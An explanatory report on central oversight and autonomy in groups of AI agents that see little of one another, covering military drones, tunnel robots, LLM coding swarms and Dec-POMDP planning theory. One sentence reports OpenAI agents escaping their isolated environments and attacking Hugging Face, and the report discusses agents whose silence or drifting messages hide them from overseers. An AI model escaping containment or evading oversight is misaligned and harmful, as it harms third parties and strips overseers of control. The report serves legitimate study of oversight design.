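# Central oversight and autonomy in groups of AI agents that see little of one another

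## Who sees what and who decides

An AI agent is a computer system that observes its surroundings, acts on them, and chooses its next action based on what it then observes, usually in pursuit of a goal that a person has set. Self-driving cars and chess programs are examples. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) examines a newer kind that runs on a large language model, a neural network that produces text by predicting the next word. Software around the model turns its output into actions, such as running a program or searching a database, and feeds the results back to the model as text.

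In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use the term "multi-agent system" wherever two or more agents can influence what the others do or know. That influence can come through a message, a folder that two programs both write to, or the sight of another robot turning a corner. In many groups, little information passes between agents, and each acts on only a small part of what the group knows. Theorists model groups with a shared goal as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, in which each agent acts on its own observations.

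Most such groups have a centre, meaning the person, program or AI model that can instruct the whole group. The centre may be an officer with a tablet or an orchestrator, which is a language-model agent that assigns work to other agents and checks their results. Contact is any exchange of messages between an agent and the centre or between two agents. An autonomous phase is a period in which agents act without contact with the centre.

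### Drones, robots and language-model agents

In Ukraine, Russian forces fly attack drones that send no radio signals, including the V2U. According to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2Us found a computer able to run software that recognises and chooses targets, but none of the parts an operator would need to steer the drones. The drones still attack as a group, using visual markings. According to the Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, each drone has wings of a different colour, and the colours set the order of attack. A red drone might attack the most important target and an orange one the next. If the orange drone sees the red one miss, it takes over the red one's target.

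However, UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reports that operators can also fly the V2U by hand over a mobile-phone network, using a Ukrainian SIM card, so they can recall at least some of these drones. Different batches may carry different parts, or operators may fly the same drone with or without radio contact.

Robots that explore tunnels and caves lose contact because rock blocks radio. DARPA, the research agency of the US military, ran a competition for such robots, the Subterranean Challenge, which held its final in 2021. Only one person per team could communicate with the robots during a run, from a base station outside the course. The organisers wanted to limit human intervention and push teams towards autonomy, according to *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022). Another entrant, Team MARBLE, built robots that continue the mission when they can reach neither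 the supervisor nor each other. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) reports that the supervisor intervened five times in the team's 60-minute final run and that the fleet otherwise operated autonomously.

Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, describes how Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, ran hundreds of language-model agents at once on a single software project and got over a million lines of code out of them. Willison (2026), in a blog entry with the same title, explains that planners and sub-planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete. Fortune (2026) reports that Cursor's researchers, who were assessing their own company's product, answered "mostly yes" to the question of whether such a group could keep going for days without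 drifting from its task.

Each running copy of a language-model agent has its own context, the text the model uses to work out its next step. Many copies also have their own isolated computing environment, though the isolation can fail. METR, an evaluator of AI models, found that this happened with the OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Information that one copy finds is not available to another until it enters the second copy's context.

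### Deciding and overseeing

Coordination authority is the power to decide who does what and when. Oversight is the power to see what agents do, judge it, and correct or stop it. People use "control" for both, which causes problems because a centre can have one without the other.

Young and Kott (2016), in *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots*, give an example that helps to distinguish coordination authority from oversight. An infantry platoon has cleared a building and leaves three to five small robots behind to guard it. A chief robot could take the mission from a soldier, split it into tasks such as patrolling the second floor, assign them, and revise the plan as reports come in. Alternatively, the robots could bargain. Two robots meet in the stairwell, one estimates the burden of patrolling the stairs at 15.3 and the other at 12.7, and the robot with the lower estimate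 takes the job. The chief holds coordination authority in the first arrangement, and the robots hold it jointly in the second. Neither arrangement determines the level of oversight, since the soldier could watch the robots closely or ignore them in both.

Pasika, a system the Lviv company Sine Engineering makes for Ukrainian drones, also lets an operator delegate the flying while keeping the decision to attack. According to The Straits Times, the drones plan their own flight paths to an area and circle there, in radio contact with one another, until the operator tells them to strike targets the operator has identified.

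Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice*, a Romanian news report that relays the account of an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, describes a version of Russia's Molniya drone that has a camera and a flight computer but no control antenna, video link or radio emissions. The drone follows waypoints programmed before launch. Drones sent out this way carry out a central plan that nobody supervises. If the plan becomes outdated ten minutes into the flight, no one will notice and no one can recall them. At the end of the route the software searches for a target, identifies it and attacks, so the centre has also given up the decision that the Pasika operator kept.

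But the two powers affect each other. Young and Kott point out that a human controller can easily follow a chief robot's plan and approve or change it, whereas the results of bargaining between robots are harder to understand and direct. A centre that hands over coordination may therefore have to work harder to oversee the robots, even if every camera stays on. Central planning, however, depends on regular reports, and radio often fails in buildings and mountains.

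In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues define oversight as requiring that the people responsible be able to interpret what agents do and to intervene. By that definition, an operator who watches live video from twenty drones but cannot stop any of them lacks oversight. They add that agents work at machine speed, so a failure can spread through a group before a person has time to react.

### Who can see whom

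Mutual observability is how well agents can see one another's actions and situations. Central visibility is how well the centre can see the agents' actions and situations. Either can be high while the other is low.

| | High central visibility | Low central visibility |
|---|---|---|
| **High mutual observability** | Underground robots within radio range of one another and of the base station | V2U drones that recognise one another's wings and send nothing to an operator |
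| **Low mutual observability** | Language-model workers that report to one orchestrator and see only their own tasks | Underground robots, each alone and beyond radio range |

Team MARBLE's fleet appears in two opposite corners of the table, and it could move from one to the other within minutes. When its robots come within range of each other, they share where they have been and where they plan to go, which reduces duplicated work. When they can also reach the base station, the supervisor can see the whole search. A few bends further into the tunnel, the robots lose contact with both each other and the base station. A group's observability can therefore change over time, and a system that runs well in one corner of the table has to cope with the others.

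Reid and colleagues (2025) describe an arrangement in which an orchestrator breaks a job into sub-tasks, assigns them to specialised agents, and tracks overall progress. The agents generally cannot see the full task, so if the orchestrator divides the job badly, the mistake passes to all of them and none is well placed to notice it. Groups of drones can work in a similar way. UNN's *Group control of drones has allowed the delivery of supplies* describes Ukrainian software that plans collision-free routes for a whole group of supply drones and shows them all in one interface. The drones have little need to see one another as long as the plan works. The operator takes manual control only in the last minutes of a mission.

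The V2U's corner is the most worrying of the four, because the group can act together and the centre cannot tell what it is doing. Agents can manage a fair amount of teamwork by sight alone. *Decentralized UAV Swarms for Ground Target Protection in GPS- and Communication-Denied Environments* (Silveria, Marques de Araujo and colleagues, 2026) describes defensive drones that encircle a moving ground target and intercept hostile drones. They use only onboard sensors, and each estimates the positions of the others from relative measurements. The method worked on real robots without messages or satellite navigation.

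This kind of teamwork breaks down easily, however. A V2U that loses sight of the drone ahead of it in the order may move out of turn and lead its followers to do the same, and a centre that receives nothing from the drones cannot correct the order. Good coordination also does not imply good judgement. Calibre Defence, a defence publication, relays one observer's report that seven V2Us formed a circle above the Ukrainian village of Velykyi Burluk and then dived towards cars and people in the market place. If the report is accurate, the drones coordinated well, but it leaves open whether they mistook their target or whether anyone could have called them off.

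When agents see little of one another, the group mostly loses efficiency because agents repeat each other's work or get in each other's way. Errors go uncorrected when the central overseer has a poor view of the agents, including errors that all the agents share and so wouldn't discover by observing one another.

### Why the view is poor

Sometimes a better view is impossible, at least for the moment. Rock may block the signals between robots, or one language-model agent may need a fact that is in another's context, with no channel between them. Robots can move to a place with reception, and designers can add relays or shared files, but until then the agents and the centre have to manage with what they know.

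More often the information could get through, but it would take up too much of a radio link's capacity or a person's attention. In the early rounds of the Subterranean Challenge, Team CERBERUS's supervisor worked at different computers for different robots, and before the final the team put everything on a single machine. *Modular, Resilient, and Scalable System Design Approaches* (2024), which reviews lessons from the competition, cites an analysis of the final that called the human teammate "often the critical performance limiter". Those supervisors had no other task, whereas the soldier in Young and Kott's example has to go on fighting with the platoon and can spare the robots only a little attention.

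Language-model agents can produce far more text than people can read. Lin mentions trillions of tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. One trillion tokens is roughly 750 billion words, which would take a person more than 5,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break. A central overseer can therefore have every word on file and still see almost none of it. Reid and colleagues add that the messages agents send each other can drift into forms that people cannot readily follow, so extra readers would solve only part of the problem.

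Sometimes the centre chooses not to see its agents, because radio gives away whoever transmits. According to a Hoover Institution note, electronic-warfare sensors are good at locating the source of an emission. *New enemy tactic*, a report on the Ukrainian news site Censor.NET, quotes an adviser to the defence minister as saying that Russian forces now deliberately fly the Lancet, another attack drone, in complete radio silence so that defenders cannot quickly identify it. Young and Kott suggest a milder rule for ground robots, which would open a radio link only when the other robot is in view, so that failed calls do not waste energy and give the enemy clues.

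Members of the group also need to hear from one another. *Agent swarms* (2022), a study of cooperation when messages are scarce, argues that all members must keep sending their locations. If they stop, each agent's beliefs about the others go out of date, it can no longer aim its messages properly, and the swarm's network breaks down.

Agents that stay silent to hide from an adversary also hide from their own overseer. If a drone sends no radio signals, its operator can't tell whether it is on course, has crashed or has picked the wrong target. Russian forces have also used drones that do transmit. The Kyiv Independent's *'Very difficult to defeat'* describes a strike on a business centre in Kyiv, of which Russian forces released footage on 29 September 2026. According to a Ukrainian presidential adviser, a second drone circled at nearly three kilometres, relaying signals to the attacking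 drone and sending back video of the attack. Relays like this let a distant operator watch a drone's video and correct its flight, but they require transmitters in the air over a defended city.

Most research on oversight has dealt with one agent at a time. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, a call for research proposals, warns that single-agent methods may not scale to large populations, and asks for methods that work when the overseer sees only part of what happens. It also allows for settings where central mechanisms are infeasible or unwelcome. Team MARBLE's supervisor could intervene five times in an hour, while whoever launches a silent Molniya cannot intervene after take-off. Anyone who sends out a group of agents has to work out which decisions must stay with the centre and how long the rest can go unsupervised.

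## What is lost when no one sees the whole

For a small job, a planner can calculate how much a group loses when each agent acts only on its own view. The usual tool is the Dec-POMDP, a model of agents with a shared goal and separate observations. The left-hand column below lists the model's parts, as given in Amato's *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and the right-hand column applies them to two robots searching a tunnel for survivors.

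| Part | What it specifies | Two robots in a tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Who acts | The two robots |
| States | Every situation the world can be in, and the chance of starting in each | Where the robots and survivors are, and which passages are blocked |
| Actions | What each agent can do at each step | Drive on, turn back, lift rubble |
| Transition probabilities | The chance of each next state, given the present state and everyone's actions | Rubble moves nine times in ten if both robots lift, never if one does |
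| Reward | One score for the whole team, given the state and everyone's actions | 100 for freeing a survivor, minus 1 for each step |
| Observations | What each agent can sense | Heat ahead, or no heat |
| Observation probabilities | The chance of each combination of observations, given the actions and the new state | A heat camera misses a survivor one time in five |
| Horizon or discount | The number of steps, or a factor that makes later rewards count for less | 60 steps of battery life |

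At each step, all the agents act at the same time, the state changes, each agent receives its own observation, and the team receives one reward. The agents never see the state itself, so each needs a policy, a rule that chooses its next action based on all its past actions and observations. Solving a Dec-POMDP means finding the set of policies, one per agent, with the highest expected total reward. Amato warns that policies that react only to the latest observation can do arbitrarily worse than those that use the whole history. For example, a robot that sensed heat behind a rockfall ten steps ago needs to remember it.

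The centralised counterpart keeps every row of the table and changes only who knows what. One controller receives all the observations and chooses everyone's actions. Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray (2026), in *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*, use the standard name for it, the multiagent POMDP. The controller doesn't see the state either, but it can condense its records into a belief, which is a probability for each state. After the agents take the joint action a and receive the joint observation o, its belief in a state s′ becomes

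b′(s′) = η × O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

Here T is the transition probability, O is the observation probability, and η scales the results so they add up to 1. The controller works out which states the world has probably moved to, then gives more weight to those that make the observations likely. An agent in a Dec-POMDP cannot do this calculation because it lacks the other agents' observations.

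On average, the best central controller does at least as well as the best separate agents, since it could ignore the extra information and follow their policies. The loss from a divided view is the difference between the best central result and the best separate one.

### When messages are free

Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, first published in 2002, prove that agents with a shared reward lose nothing by truthfully reporting every observation. The proof assumes that messages do not reduce that reward, arrive at once and without error, and can carry everything an agent has just observed. If agents report everything instead of following a plan in which they sometimes keep quiet or mislead each other, each can reconstruct what the others would have told it under that plan and act exactly as it would have acted then, so the team earns at least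 as much. Pynadath and Tambe do not have to assume honesty, because it follows from the shared reward. An agent with aims of its own might do better by lying.

Once everyone reports everything, all the agents hold the same history. A single policy can map that history to an action for each agent, as the central controller does, so the Dec-POMDP becomes its centralised counterpart. This requires no separate controller, because every agent can run the same calculation and carry out its own part of the answer, provided they all break ties the same way. With free messages, then, a group can have all the benefits of a central view without giving any one member authority to coordinate the rest, though it may still want a centre for oversight.

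### Two agents with unreliable readings

Two agents must decide whether to lift a beam together. The state is equally likely to be good or bad, and each agent has a private reading of it that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. If both lift, the team earns 10 in the good state and loses 20 in the bad one. If only one lifts, it loses 5. If neither lifts, it earns 0.

A centre with both readings acts only if both are good. If one is good and the other bad, they cancel out and the two states are again equally likely. Acting would then earn an average of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, so the centre holds. It also holds when both readings are bad. The probability that the state is good and both readings are good is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32. The probability that the state is bad but both readings are good is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02. The centre's average is therefore 0.32 × 10 − 0.02 × 20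 = 2.8.

Now each agent sees only its own reading. The best they can do is act on a good reading and hold on a bad one. They still collect the 2.8 from the cases where both readings are good. But the readings disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, and then one agent acts alone and they lose 5. This lowers their average by 0.32 × 5 = 1.6, to 2.8 − 1.6 = 1.2.

Two agents using separate rules do best when each follows its own reading. Each can always act, never act, follow its reading or do the opposite, which makes sixteen pairs of rules. If both follow their readings they earn 1.2 points, if neither ever acts they earn 0, and the other fourteen pairs all lose points. Choosing among the rules at random only averages these results, so it cannot earn more than 1.2.

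The gap of 1.6 is the most the team can gain by sharing readings, so it should stay silent if the exchange itself would take away more than 1.6 per round. If only one agent can report, the team recovers half of the gap, or 0.8, because the listener can hold whenever the sender's reading is bad. The sender still acts on its own good reading without knowing what the listener saw, so the team can get the full 2.8 only if the listener replies.

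The loss arises because the two actions have to fit together. If acting alone cost nothing, the same separate rules would earn 2.8, as much as the centre. The loss also depends on how good the readings are:

| Readings that are right | Centre | Best separate rules | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 1.55 | 0 | 1.55 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 3.95 | 3.05 | 0.9 |
| 100% | 5 | 5 | 0 |

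At 70% the separate agents should never act, while a centre can still benefit from two good readings. Sharing readings doesn't help at either end of the table, which agrees with Pynadath and Tambe's general result that messages make no difference when every agent sees the state or when none senses anything.

### Why good separate rules are hard to find

A person can check sixteen pairs of rules by hand. In longer jobs, an agent needs an action for every history it might have, so the number of policies grows very quickly. By a formula that Amato gives, an agent with two possible observations has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 possible histories over four steps. With three actions to choose from, it has 3¹⁵ policies, or about 14 million. Two such agents have about 206 trillion pairs of policies, and a fifth step raises the number to roughly 4 × 10²⁹.

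A centre that sees everything has even more policies to choose from than agents with divided information, but its problem is easier because it can deal with one belief at a time. Its best action for a given belief does not depend on what it would have done under a different one, so it can start at the last step and work backwards, a method known as dynamic programming. Mahajan and Mannan (2013), in *Decentralized stochastic control*, explain that this fails when the information is divided because the reward an agent can expect depends on the rules the others follow, both before and after the present step. In the beam example, an agent with a good reading can't tell whether to act until it knows what its partner does on a good reading and on a bad one.

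*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman 2013, a paper from 2000) uses a tiling puzzle to prove how hard it can be to plan for agents when none of them sees the whole. The puzzle has an enormous floor and a list of which tiles may lie next to which. Two agents each learn the position of one randomly chosen square, but not the other's, and name a tile for it. The team loses a point if the squares are neighbours and the list doesn't allow those tiles side by side, or if the squares are the same and the tiles differ. The agents can be certain of losing nothing only if they have agreed in advance on a correct tiling of the whole floor. Deciding whether such a tiling exists is extremely hard, so deciding whether a perfect joint policy exists must be at least as hard.

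Dec-POMDPs with a finite horizon are NEXP-complete, even for two agents, which puts them among the hardest problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. The central controller's problem is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Bernstein and colleagues proved that no algorithm solves every Dec-POMDP in polynomial time. Researchers suspect the same of the central problem but have not proved it. In the worst case, exact methods take exponential time for the central problem and most likely doubly exponential time for a Dec-POMDP, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. These results apply when the horizon is shorter than the number of states. With an infinite horizon, no algorithm can solve every case of either problem, under several common definitions of the best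 policy.

Pynadath and Tambe work out how the difficulty changes with what the agents see and whether messages are free:

| What the agents see | No messages, or messages at a cost | Free messages |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent sees the whole state | P-complete | P-complete |
| Together they see the whole state | NEXP-complete | P-complete |
| Together they see part of it | NEXP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
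| They see nothing | NP-complete | NP-complete |

P-complete problems are the easy ones in this table because a computer can solve them in polynomial time, although a large number of states can still make them impractical. The second row is the most useful to a designer because it shows that agents whose sensors jointly cover everything still face the hardest kind of planning problem until they can pool what they sense. Switching off every sensor makes a team's planning problem easier, moving it from NEXP-complete to NP-complete, but Pynadath and Tambe expect such a team to earn less reward.

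All of these are worst cases for exact solutions. A particular pair of robots may have a simple problem, and a planner may find good policies without being able to prove that they are the best. Amato adds that most real problems are too large to solve exactly. When a team of separate agents does worse than a central controller, some of the shortfall may therefore come from a poor plan rather than from missing information. Better planning before the agents set out could reduce that part of the shortfall, as could more contact.

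### Training together, acting apart

Much of that planning now happens through reinforcement learning, in which agents improve by trial and error. The most common approach for teams is central training with separate execution. During training, often in a simulator, the learning program can use information that no agent will have later, including the true state and the other agents' policies. After training, each agent runs its own policy on its own observations. Amato describes two main families of methods. In one, the program learns a score for the whole team and splits it into parts that each agent can maximise alone. In the other, it trains a critic, a component that evaluates the agents' actions with the full information and is dropped after training.

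Central training cannot supply a reading that an agent lacks when it has to act. In the beam example, it can find the rules that earn 1.2, but it can't reach 2.8. It can, however, help the agents settle on rules that fit together. If neither agent ever lifts, neither can gain by changing its own rule, because it would lift alone and lose 5. Agents that learn separately could get stuck there, earning 0. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) point out the same weakness, in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, in methods that improve one decision-maker's strategy at a time. Such methods stop when no single change helps, which may be well short of the best joint result.

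A centre that keeps control during the mission avoids this problem but has to choose among all possible combinations of the agents' actions. Ten agents with five actions each have nearly ten million combinations at every step. Amato therefore says that full central control may perform better than central training with separate execution but scales less well.

### Planning on what everyone knows

Agents can also share their records late. Mahajan and Mannan distinguish delayed sharing, where each agent's records reach the others a fixed number of steps later, from periodic sharing, where the agents exchange all their records at regular intervals. With a ten-step delay, an agent at step 47 has the others' records up to step 37. If the agents instead share every ten steps, it has them up to step 40 and catches up at step 50.

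When agents share records only after a delay, reducing those records to an estimate of the state at the time they were made can lose useful information. The control theorist Hans Witsenhausen had asserted that nothing would be lost. Varaiya and Walrand refuted him with an example, which *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures* (2021) sets out again, that has only two team members, three steps and a delay of two steps. An estimate of the past state leaves out what each member may have seen and done privately since the last shared record, and the others need to allow for that.

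Nayyar and colleagues' common-information method uses an imaginary coordinator that sees only the information that all the agents share. The coordinator can't tell an agent what to do, because it hasn't seen the agent's private observations. Instead, it gives each agent a prescription, a table that lists an action for each thing the agent might privately have seen. An example is "Act if your reading is good, otherwise hold." Each agent looks up its own reading and takes the action listed for it.

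The coordinator's problem is an ordinary single-controller POMDP, so standard techniques apply, including working backwards from the last step. The coordinator's belief covers the state of the world and also what each agent may be holding in its private memory, which Witsenhausen's summary lacked. The coordinator is imaginary, and because it uses only information that every agent has, each agent can work out all the prescriptions for itself. Nayyar and colleagues prove that the team loses nothing by planning this way.

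Their smallest example can be applied to the beam. Suppose each agent sees a public light, either red or green, as well as its private reading. Each agent then has four combinations of inputs and so 2⁴ = 16 rules, which makes 16 × 16 = 256 pairs of rules to compare. The coordinator can plan for red and green separately. For each colour it compares the 16 pairs of prescriptions from the original example, so it makes 32 comparisons.

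The saving shrinks as private information builds up. If an agent has k yes-or-no readings it has not yet shared, its prescription must cover 2ᵏ possibilities, and with two actions there are 2 to the power 2ᵏ possible prescriptions. One unshared reading allows 4 prescriptions, three allow 256, and five allow more than 4 billion. The method shows that the difficulty Bernstein and colleagues identified comes from private history, but does not remove it. The longer agents go without pooling their records, the more private history they have to plan around.

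Frequent sharing can make approximate answers feasible to compute. *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (2023) covers cases such as a one-step delay, and replaces the full shared history with its last few steps. Under certain conditions, cooperating agents can then learn a near-equilibrium in quasi-polynomial time, which grows only somewhat faster than polynomial time. In a near-equilibrium, no agent can gain much by changing its policy alone. This does not guarantee the best joint result, because the pair that never lifts the beam is also in a near-equilibrium.

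### Contact that comes and goes

Models with fixed delays or regular intervals suit a scheduled network better than a tunnel or a jammed radio band, where contact depends on where the agents are and what they do. In March 2026, Al-Husseini and colleagues published a model for such cases, the semi-decentralised POMDP. It adds one part to the Dec-POMDP, a probability distribution for how long each agent must wait before it can next share information. The distribution can depend on the state and on the agents' actions, so an agent can move to a place where it expects to regain contact.

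An agent is in contact when its waiting time is zero. It then posts its history to a shared record, called a blackboard, and reads what the others have posted. A central policy chooses actions for all the agents in contact, while every agent out of contact follows its own policy, based on its own memory. The model reduces to the centralised model if all agents are always in contact, and to the Dec-POMDP if none ever are. Al-Husseini and colleagues prove that the model also covers delayed sharing and messages that carry a penalty, and solving it remains NEXP-complete.

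RS-SDA\*, a search algorithm, solves this problem by building the joint policy one decision at a time. It keeps a list of unfinished policies, each with an optimistic estimate of the reward it could still reach. At each step it takes the policy with the highest estimate, fills in one more decision, recalculates the estimates and puts the results back on the list. The estimates never fall below what is achievable, so when a finished policy reaches the top of the list, no other can beat it. The algorithm reduces computation by merging histories that call for the same treatment and by using dynamic programming for the periods when agents are in contact.

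Al-Husseini and colleagues ran it on small planning problems with two agents. The table gives the best average reward for each, with the number of steps in brackets:

| Problem | No contact | Occasional contact | Constant contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger (10) | 15.18 | 34.72 | 60.51 |
| Medical evacuation (7) | 3.27 | 6.36 | 6.62 |
| Firefighting (5) | −7.07 | −7.07 | −6.98 |
| Box pushing (5) | 107.73 | 109.09 | 109.09 |
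| Mars rovers, contact near drill sites (6) | 18.62 | 20.06 | 20.07 |
| Mars rovers, contact near survey sites (6) | 18.62 | 18.62 | 20.07 |

In the medical evacuation problem, an aircraft and a ship must meet to pick up a patient and meet again at the hospital. With occasional contact, they earn about 96% of what they would earn with constant contact. However, the benchmark allows contact only when one of them has arrived and the other is one square away, just before they have to act together. The benefit of contact also depends on the horizon. Over six steps, the agents earn almost the same with constant, occasional or no contact, and over eight, agents without contact already earn 8.03 of a possible 10.88.

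The results are less encouraging in the Tiger problem, where two agents listen at two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a treasure. If both listen, they have a 75% chance of sharing their histories. That more than doubles their reward compared with no contact, but leaves them with only 57% of the central result. In the firefighting problem, even constant contact adds very little to their reward.

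The two Mars rows show that where agents make contact can matter as much as how much contact they have. Two rovers have to drill together at some sites and can survey the others alone. Contact near the drill sites recovers nearly all of the loss, while contact near the survey sites recovers none of it over six steps. A designer with only a few radio relays would do well to put them where agents have to act together.

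In the same experiments, planning also took longer when the agents' view was divided. For Tiger, the central solution took less than a second at every horizon reported. Without contact between the agents, finding the best policy took 1 second for eight steps, 6 seconds for nine and 271 seconds for ten. The evacuation problem has only 512 states, yet with occasional contact the search ran out of its 16 gigabytes of memory at eight steps. Exact planning of this kind can test ideas on small cases, but it takes too much time and memory to run a fleet of agents.

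### A shared goal and a known world

All these figures rest on strong assumptions. Pynadath and Tambe assume that each agent wants only what is best for the team and that the model is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Al-Husseini and colleagues assume that the planner knows the odds of contact before the mission begins. An enemy can change those odds by jamming the radio, and a plan that relies on a meeting point with good reception may then do worse than one designed to work without contact.

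Reinforcement learning does not need a written model, because the agents learn from trials, but they adapt to the world in which they practised. If rubble is lighter in the simulator than in the tunnel, both robots may learn policies that are perfectly coordinated but fail in the tunnel. The reward is also only the score the designer wrote down, so a high value in these models does not mean that anyone would approve of how the team achieved it.

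The beam example also assumes that the agents' errors are independent. Two cameras behind the same smoke, or two copies of one language model, may make the same mistake. If the agents' readings always agree and each is still right 80% of the time, neither agent ever acts alone, and the separate rules yield 0.5 × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20) = 2.0. That is better than 1.2, and a centre can do no better. But the agents now lift the beam in the bad state in 10% of rounds instead of 2%, and a centre can't detect these errors by comparing their readings, because the readings always match.

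## What contact costs in secrecy, bandwidth and delay

In the beam example, sharing readings gains the two agents 1.6 points a round, assuming that sharing has no drawbacks. Real messages take time, use limited bandwidth and, if sent by radio, can reveal the sender.

An enemy with bearings from two receivers can work out roughly where a message came from, and anyone who decodes it learns what the group knows and plans. Encryption protects only the contents, so armed forces practise emission control, restricting when, how strongly and in which directions their equipment transmits.

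Submarines are an extreme case. Seawater quickly absorbs short radio waves, and a long-wave transmitter is too large for a submarine to carry (Ge and Chen, 2022, *Optimal Control for Unmanned Systems with One-Way Broadcast Communication*). A submerged submarine can receive long-wave signals, but it has to surface or float an antenna to answer, and an enemy may then find it.

Ground robots have more options, since they can move to a place with better reception. Young and Kott also suggest that they keep messages short. A robot would report which area it plans to patrol, in what order, and where and when it expects to make contact again. If the robots agree on a time for the next call, they don't have to search for each other by radio.

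### How agents lose track of one another

*Agent swarms* models how a group that stops sending messages loses the ability to communicate. Its agents send narrow messages that only the intended recipient can pick up, so a sender has to know where the recipient is. Agents can locate one another only through these messages.

In the model, agent a's belief about agent b has an accuracy A between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that a aims a message at b correctly. B is the accuracy of b's belief about a. A changes over time according to

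dA/dt = −γ(A − m) + r × B × (1 − A)

The first term describes how a's information goes out of date as b moves. This happens at the rate γ, until A falls to m, the chance of finding b by luck. The second term describes what a learns from b's messages. The effective message rate r is the rate at which b sends messages, multiplied by the share that get through the surroundings. Only a fraction B of the messages that get through are on target, and they can correct only the part that a doesn't already know, 1 − A.

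Accuracy settles where the two terms cancel, at A = (γm + rB) / (γ + rB). If both agents send at the same rate over equally good links, A equals B, and the result depends only on m and the ratio r/γ. With m = 0.05:

| r/γ | Accuracy settles at |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 |

The fall near r = γ comes from a feedback loop. Agent a can aim well only if b's messages reach it, and b can aim those messages well only if it has heard from a. When both know very little, their accuracy x is small, and they gain information at a rate of about rx and lose it at a rate of γx. Accuracy therefore grows if r is larger than γ and shrinks if r is smaller. Without lucky hits, it would settle at 1 − γ/r when r is above γ and at zero otherwise. Lucky hits smooth this threshold into a steep slope.

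High accuracy takes a lot of messages. Reaching 0.80 requires an r/γ of 4.7, 0.90 requires 9.4, and 0.95 requires 18.9, so each step doubles the traffic. *Agent swarms* recommends operating on the slope, with just enough messages to hold the group together, because that keeps the risk of detection low. But this leaves little margin for lost messages. If jamming blocks half of them, accuracy drops from 0.91 to 0.81 in a group at r/γ = 10, and from 0.55 to 0.22 in a group at r/γ = 2. Where an enemy can jam as well as listen, sending more than the minimum may be safer.

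### Who takes the risk of sending

The model assumes that each message adds an amount ξ to the risk, so the chance of detection after n messages is 1 − e^(−ξn). With ξ = 0.01, that is about 10% after ten messages and 63% after a hundred.

Sending a message exposes the sender and informs only the other agents. Each agent would therefore prefer to listen while the rest transmit, but if they all do so, none hears anything. In this model, an agent can't benefit for long from listening without sending. If agent a stops sending, agent b's accuracy about a falls to 0.05, and most of b's messages miss a. At r/γ = 5, a's own accuracy then settles at 0.24 instead of 0.81. If agents broadcast in all directions, a silent agent would avoid this loss, but an enemy could intercept the messages more easily.

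Agents with a shared reward have no reason to leave the risk of sending to others, and a designer can program them all to send. The designer then has to avoid wasting messages on links that don't work. An agent can't see directly whether a hill is blocking its signal. If it hears nothing from another agent, the link may be bad, or the other agent may have lost track of it or chosen to send less.

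The round-trip-time test gets around this by using only the times of messages. Every message from b to a includes the time b last heard from a. If that was too long ago, a stops sending to b. In simulations, 20 agents each tried to send up to 20 messages every 200 time steps, and each link had a 28% chance of working. Agents that chose recipients at random, in a fixed order or by a timer kept sending messages into blocked links. Agents that used the test sent far fewer messages, and so took much less risk. In the medium term, they lost almost no accuracy on the working links.

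However, good links can also fail several times in a row by chance, and an agent that has dropped a link never tries it again. In another set of simulations, almost every message could get through if well aimed, yet the fastest-decaying groups had switched off all their links after about 30,000 steps. Occasional extra messages to random agents delayed this but didn't prevent it. *Agent swarms* suggests that agents stop dropping links after a while, or always keep a minimum number, but says either remedy can fail. A base station that used the unmodified test would eventually stop contacting robots it could still reach.

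### When silence is better

The beam example shows how much risk is worth taking to send a message. The agents earn the full 2.8 if both always report, which takes two messages a round.

The agents can send fewer messages if silence also carries information. Suppose the first agent sends a message only when its reading is good, which happens half the time, and both agents hold if it stays silent. The second agent replies to a message only if its own reading is also good. Both readings are good 34% of the time, so the team sends 0.5 + 0.34 = 0.84 messages on average and still earns 2.8. The second agent can interpret silence only after the time for a message has passed, so the agents need synchronized clocks.

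If an enemy detects each message with a small probability q, and detection costs the team D points, a message costs qD on average. A rule that gains G points over silence and needs n messages is worthwhile as long as n × qD is less than G. The last column gives the highest cost per message at which each rule still matches silence:

| Rule | Reward before message costs | Messages per round | Break-even cost per message |
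|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 1.2 | 0 | – |
| One agent always reports | 2.0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Both always report | 2.8 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Send only good news | 2.8 | 0.84 | 1.9 |
| Send only bad news | 2.8 | 0.66 | 2.4 |

If the penalty for detection is 100 points, agents that always report should stop sending messages once the enemy detects more than 0.8% of them. Agents that send only good news can continue until the enemy detects 1.9%.

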